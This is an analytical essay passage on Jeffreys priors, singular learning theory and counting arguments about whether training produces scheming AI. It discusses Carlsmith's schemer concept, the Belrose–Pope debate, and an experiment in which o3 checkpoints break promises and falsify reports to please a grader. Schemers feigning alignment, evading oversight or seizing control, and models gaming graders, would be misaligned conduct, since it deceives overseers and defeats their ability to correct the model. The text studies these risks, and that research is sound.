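The weak directions discussed so far have small but positive lengths. When a neural network computes the reward, some directions can have zero length at some weights and positive length at others. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) calls a model regular at a point if its Fisher matrix is positive-definite there, and singular otherwise. Nearly all neural network architectures have singular points.

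Suppose a network with one hidden unit gives an object of size x the reward a·tanh(bx). An agent decides whether to take an object of size 1, and then whether to take one of size 2. Leaving an object brings no reward. If a = 0, changing b has no effect, and if b = 0, changing a has no effect. The Fisher matrix has rank 2 almost everywhere, but rank 1 on these two lines and rank 0 where they cross. Every point on the lines represents the same goal, which is indifference to both objects.

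The Jeffreys density is zero on both lines. In this network, the larger object's reward is always between one and two times the smaller object's, so the range of possible behavior narrows to a point at indifference. The prior probability that the smaller object's reward is within 0.1α of zero is 0.3%, compared with 3.2% when b is fixed at a value so large that both objects have the reward a. Adding one weight to the network therefore makes near-indifference more than ten times less probable.

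Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed using algebraic geometry, explains how this affects learning. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, ℓ. The total prior probability of parameters whose predictions are within a KL divergence t of the truth shrinks roughly as t^ℓ as t approaches 0, apart from logarithmic factors. After n observations, the log marginal likelihood includes a penalty of ℓ log n (*Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, 2026). A regular model with d parameters has ℓ = d/2, and a singular model typically has a smaller value. Bayesian learning therefore penalizes the simple hypotheses at singular points less than their number of parameters would suggest. Singular points usually make up a negligible part of the parameter space, but *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) explains that the geometry around them determines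 how learning proceeds as data accumulate.

Jeffreys' rule removes this advantage. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) notes that the Jeffreys prior is zero at singularities, which makes the learning coefficient ℓ at least d/2. For the network above, if the agent is truly indifferent, a uniform prior on a bounded range of a and b gives ℓ = 1/2, while the Jeffreys prior gives ℓ = 1. The expected loss in predicting the next observation is about ℓ/n, so the Jeffreys prior roughly doubles it. But the uniform prior's advantage depends on how the network is parameterized, and Jeffreys' rule was meant to avoid that kind of dependence.

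Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the theory to reinforcement learning. They prove that a learning coefficient calculated from regret governs how a posterior over policies concentrates. In a small grid environment, training moved in sudden steps from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret, as they predicted. Their result concerns policies trained on a known reward, so it does not give a prior over rewards.

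Some networks have singular regions with positive volume. For example, a ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its input is negative, so if its input is negative in every situation, small changes to its incoming weights have no effect. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, measured how common such redundancy is. They generated 5,000 random networks of each shape and estimated each network's functional dimension, the number of independent ways that small changes to its weights can alter its output. The table gives the share of networks that reached the maximum possible dimension.

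| Units per layer | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

If these networks computed rewards, the determinant would be zero for all but a few percent of the deeper ones, even after we removed the redundancy that every ReLU network has. The quotient space solves the problem less neatly here than it did for linear rewards, because its dimension varies from place to place. A volume defined for the highest dimension gives no weight to the lower-dimensional parts, which may contain the simplest goals. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, also show that two settings of the weights can compute the same function but have different functional dimensions. The rank of the matrix can therefore depend on the weights as well as on the reward function they compute.

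Sun and Nielsen (2019), in *Lightlike Neuromanifolds, Occam's Razor and Deep Learning*, conclude that the Jeffreys prior is "not well defined" for such networks. They damp the Fisher matrix and multiply the density by a bell-shaped factor that favors small weights. The resulting prior is proper, but they acknowledge that the damping again makes it depend on the parameterization.

### Mixtures of goals

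A population of agents with different goals is another singular model, because if one kind of agent's share of the population is zero, its goal has no effect on the data. Statisticians call this a mixture model, and Grazian and Robert (2017), in *Jeffreys priors for mixture estimation*, worked out when Jeffreys' rule gives a usable prior for it. The prior is proper if only the proportions are unknown. Knowing which component produced each observation could only add information, so the unnormalized prior is bounded by the one for that case, which is proportional to a Dirichlet(1/2) density and has finite mass.

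The rule can fail when the components are unknown. Suppose each robot in a population picks a position x on a line, with a reward of −(x − μ)², where μ is the favorite position of that robot's kind. At temperature α, a soft-optimal robot's choices follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance α/2. We see one choice from each robot but not the robot's kind. If there are two kinds in known proportions, Grazian and Robert's results give a proper posterior for the two favorite positions. With three or more kinds, the posterior is improper, however many robots we observe. All the observed choices might have come from the other kinds, so the data can't rule out an extremely distant favorite position for any one kind. The prior gives infinite mass to such positions, which makes the posterior improper.

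Grazian and Robert therefore use Jeffreys' rule only for the proportions and choose other priors for the components. They tested this on the velocities of 82 galaxies with a model that allowed ten groups, and found five groups with proportions above zero.

This particular failure does not occur when robots choose between two options. Suppose we see several choices from each robot, and each kind of robot has its own unknown reward gap. If we knew every robot's kind, the prior on the gaps would be a product of arcsine laws, which has finite mass. Not knowing the kinds can only reduce the information, so the prior stays proper.

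## What the prior contributes to counting arguments about scheming

An AI could behave well in training because it shares its developers' goals, or because good behavior now will help it pursue some other goal later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls an AI a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power for itself or for other AIs. He estimates a probability of about 25% that an AI will be a schemer if developers use ordinary methods to train it and it is goal-directed, somewhat more capable than humans, and aware of how it is being trained. He thinks several arguments for expecting schemers draw on the same claim, that many goals lead to scheming and few lead to good behavior for other reasons. Counting goals in this way requires a measure over them, and the Jeffreys prior is a candidate.

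### Carlsmith's argument

Suppose developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins during each training episode. Carlsmith considers four kinds of AI that would earn high reward:

- a training saint, which values exactly what the developers reward;
- an AI with a misgeneralized goal, which values something so closely tied to gold coins that pursuing it collects them anyway;
- a reward seeker, which values the reward itself;
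- a schemer, which values something beyond the episode, such as the number of paperclips over all time, and earns reward as a step toward power.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Training saints, reward seekers and AIs with misgeneralized goals all need fairly specific goals.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as scheming is a good way to pursue it.
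3. So there are "more" schemers that earn high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument, and he hesitates over the last step, which would follow if training were equally likely to select each individual AI that earns high reward. But stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the method that adjusts a network's weights in small steps, may favor some kinds of AI over others. He compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner. Even if Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may prefer Mexican food.

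The version that persuades him is the "hazy counting argument". There seem to be many ways for an AI to end up a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a good reason to think training avoids it. He calls this version unprincipled and informal. He also notes that the space of goals seems infinite, so "count" is loose shorthand for a measure, although a real computer can store only finitely many settings of a network's weights.

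### The dispute over indifference

In the essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope apply the same reasoning to a case where we know the answer. A neural network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the examples is 19,999 raised to a power of almost 100 million. Nearly all of these functions get nearly all the remaining problems wrong. If SGD picked one at random, the network would learn nothing beyond its examples, but networks do generalize. Larger networks can represent more of the bad functions, yet they usually generalize better.

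Networks can represent the bad functions, so a limit on what they can represent doesn't explain why SGD avoids them. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained networks to fit their training data while doing no better than chance on new data. These networks are often close to the ones that SGD finds.

Belrose and Pope conclude that both counts misuse the principle of indifference. They consider a narrower principle from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would apply indifference only to variables that explain the others. Goals might be such variables if an AI had a separate internal goal that drove its behavior, but Belrose and Pope think talk of goals merely summarizes patterns of behavior. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

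Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has used counting arguments himself, replied that they should have counted programs or settings of a network's weights instead of functions. A simple function has many more implementations than a complicated one, because a short program leaves more room for extra code that does nothing. Under this count, a network is more likely to learn to add than to memorize, so the addition example is no longer a counterexample. Belrose answered that it then becomes an empirical question whether more weight settings correspond to schemers than to training saints.

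Carlsmith's reply to the essay extended the restaurant example. Suppose Bob's city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and we know nothing about his taste. Chinese is a sensible guess, even if counting movie theaters and golf courses misled us last week because Bob prefers golf. Evidence about what SGD favors would matter far more than the count, but it could make scheming seem either more or less likely. If SGD generalizes well because it is biased toward simple functions, it might also be biased toward schemers, whose goals can be very simple.

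Belrose also explained why some counts seem reasonable. If one of 1,000 townspeople is a murderer, we count each person as one possibility because we care about convicting the right person. She sees no equally natural way to divide up goals.

### What invariance settles

The Jeffreys prior addresses part of this complaint. Once we choose the situations, the available actions and the model of rationality, it gives the same share of schemers however we write down the reward function. We also don't need to settle whether goals cause behavior or only summarize it, because the prior measures the volume of policies.

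But on the addition problems, Jeffreys' rule leads to the same failed prediction as counting functions. If each of the 100 million problems is a state with 19,999 actions, and every policy is allowed, then choices in different states are independent, as in the example of the 100 rooms. The 992 correct answers therefore provide no information about the other problems, and the expected accuracy on a new problem is 1/19,999, or 0.005%. Restricting the policies would fix the prediction, but Jeffreys' rule doesn't determine which restriction to use.

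### If behavior means training behavior

Carlsmith's argument concerns which goal an AI has, given that it earns high reward. The post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains why training behavior may not reveal that goal. An AI that seeks reward, a schemer with a long-term goal and an AI with a patchwork of goals suited to its training can all do exactly what training rewards most, yet they may act very differently after deployment. The schemer might disable oversight, while the AI with the patchwork of goals would be unlikely to carry out any unfamiliar plan competently.

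If we compute the Fisher metric from training behavior alone, all these AIs are at distance zero from one another, so they occupy a single point of the quotient space. The Jeffreys prior gives a density at that point but doesn't divide it between schemers and non-schemers, which is the division the counting argument is about. As with the junction's hidden parameter λ, a reference prior can't determine this division, and more training data can't revise it.

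In practice, a schemer might not imitate an aligned AI perfectly. Suppose it misbehaves on average once in every 10,000 training tasks, while the aligned AI never does. The Fisher distance between them is then 0.02 for a single task. Even after 10,000 tasks, there is a 37% chance that the schemer has not misbehaved. An aligned AI that makes honest mistakes of the same kind at the same rate would be at distance zero from the schemer.

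### An experiment that separates goals

We can sometimes separate such goals by changing what an AI believes about its situation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test whether language models do what their developers want or what earns a high score from the grader, the automated process that evaluates their outputs. In ordinary training, these are usually the same.

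The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership prefer, so the model had no examples of AI behavior to imitate. Putting the same claims in a prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might have disbelieved them or recognized that it was being tested.

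The documents had to contrast the two parties' preferences. In early experiments they described only one party's preference, and models used it to guess what the others wanted. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favors a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership did too.

In the main honesty test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise. The Fisher distances are calculated from these rates, on a scale where always breaking the promise and never breaking it are π apart.

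| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Fisher distance for one choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.35 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 1.79 |

Before this fine-tuning, the late checkpoint broke its promise at nearly the 87% rate shown in the table. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless coding choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew from the early to the late checkpoints, while the results of conflicts between the other parties changed comparatively little. Training that led a model to cheat on coding tests had a similar effect. For one coding choice, the average shift toward the grader's preference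 rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most tests, but the model trained to please users appeared to favor the grader slightly in three of the four. The evidence of a trend during training comes from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues also warn that more capable models might notice that someone has implanted a belief.

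The experiment does not distinguish reward seekers, which value the grader's approval for its own sake, from schemers, which seek it to protect a different goal, because both respond to the documents in the same way. In principle, developers could separate them by credibly offering high reward for a harmful action, even though they would retrain an AI that accepted. A reward seeker would accept. If a schemer believed that accepting would expose it, it would decline in order to keep its goal and its chance of deployment. An aligned AI would also decline, so we would need both tests to tell all three apart.

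### If behavior includes deployment

We could instead define the prior over behavior in both training and deployment. Schemers and aligned AIs then differ, but the share of the prior each receives depends on which situations and actions we list.

Suppose a deployed AI can either comply with its developers or seize control. An AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants staples act alike until they have control. If the model of the environment ends when the AI takes control, all such goals produce the same behavior and together count only once. The variety of schemers' goals affects the count only if the model also includes what they do with their power.

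A Jeffreys prior that allows every reward function treats all complete runs alike, as in the branching example. If there are s ways to continue after seizing control and c ways to continue after complying, the mean probability of seizing control is s/(s + c).

| What the model of deployment includes | Mean probability of seizing control |
|---|---|
| Only the choice between complying and seizing control | 50% |
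| 1,000 ways to use power after seizing control | 99.9% |
| The same, plus 1,000 ways to help people after complying | 50% |
| The same, but with 99,000 ways to help people | 1% |

If the choice itself were the quantity of interest, a reference prior would give 50% in every row, because the question we asked has two possible answers.

The same problem arises within a single situation. If an AI has k possible actions and its developers intend one of them, the expected probability of the intended action is 1/k. For example, if an AI finds an error in a safety report and can either disclose it or hide it, the expected probability of disclosure is 1/2. If we list three ways to hide the error (leaving it out, changing the numbers and deleting the file), it falls to 1/4. If we also list nine ways to word the disclosure, it rises to 9/12, or 3/4.

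By Chentsov's theorem, splitting one outcome into several leaves the prior unchanged if the split carries no information about the agent, as when a coin toss decides which file the AI deletes. But if the AI can prefer one file to another, listing the files separately adds a dimension of behavior. The theorem doesn't cover that case, and the prior changes.

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token replies, and almost all are gibberish. A Jeffreys prior over these replies therefore gives almost all of its expected probability to behavior that is neither aligned nor scheming. We could restrict the list of actions to sensible replies, but the result would then depend on how many sensible ways there are to say each thing.

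The number of situations also matters. Suppose an AI faces ten separate situations, each with one intended and one harmful action. If the prior allows every policy, the AI favors the intended action in all ten with probability 1/1,024, and the harmful action in all ten with the same probability. The other 1,022 patterns are mixed, so the unrestricted prior gives more probability to inconsistent agents than to aligned or consistently harmful ones. If a single weight on honesty determines all ten choices, the AI favors all the intended actions or all the harmful ones, each with probability 1/2.

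### From volume to the results of training

Even if everyone agreed on the situations and actions, a schemer's share of the volume would not be the probability that training produces one. Belrose has since studied a measure more closely connected to training, the probability that randomly chosen weights would give nearly the same behavior as a particular trained network (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*). For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability is about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. These estimates are more useful for comparing networks, since networks that overfit their training data occupy smaller regions of weight space than networks that generalize well.

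This fits what Scherlis and Belrose call the volume hypothesis, that training tends to produce behaviors that fill more of weight space. In the strong form of the hypothesis, training draws samples from a Bayesian posterior whose prior is related to how developers initialize the weights. Scherlis and Belrose think the strong form is probably false for real networks but find weaker versions reasonable, including one that compares separate regions of low loss.

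The Jeffreys prior removes the differences in volume that this hypothesis relies on, because it gives equal probability to equally distinguishable regions, however much of weight space they fill. Suppose a toy network has a single weight w and computes the reward gap between two options as w³. Drawing w from a standard normal distribution gives a 36% probability that the gap is less than 0.1 in either direction. The Jeffreys prior at temperature α = 1 gives 3.2%. If developers trained many such networks and training barely moved the weights, 36% would be the better prediction. Cubing w makes near-indifference common, but the Jeffreys prior does not reflect this effect because the effect depends on how the network represents rewards.

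Natural gradient descent uses the Fisher metric to take steps in the space of functions instead of the space of weights. Scherlis and Belrose argue that this gives up some of the advantage that simple functions have in ordinary training, and suggest that the method would reduce training loss very efficiently but generalize badly. They give the same explanation for why popular optimizers such as Adam, which they regard as approximations to natural gradient descent, often generalize worse than SGD.

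Dependence on the parameterization is a defect in a neutral prior, but it may help predict the results of training. A network's architecture is part of the process that produces the AI, whereas writing a reward as w or 1/w is only a choice of notation. If the volume hypothesis is roughly right, a counting argument should compare how much of weight space schemers and non-schemers occupy. Scherlis and Belrose's method measures the region around one network at a time and judges similarity on a chosen set of inputs. If those inputs come only from training, the region around a schemer could also contain aligned networks.

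Training also selects among the networks it reaches. Carlsmith illustrates this by supposing that there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of SGD can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and a large training run might include more than a million. But reward can drive this selection only if schemers and non-schemers earn different amounts of it. They might, because a schemer has to work out how good behavior serves its long-term goal and look for chances to escape. Carlsmith guesses that this extra work hurts a schemer substantially more than having a simpler goal helps it, if it helps at all, although he is unsure whether either effect is large enough to change the outcome.
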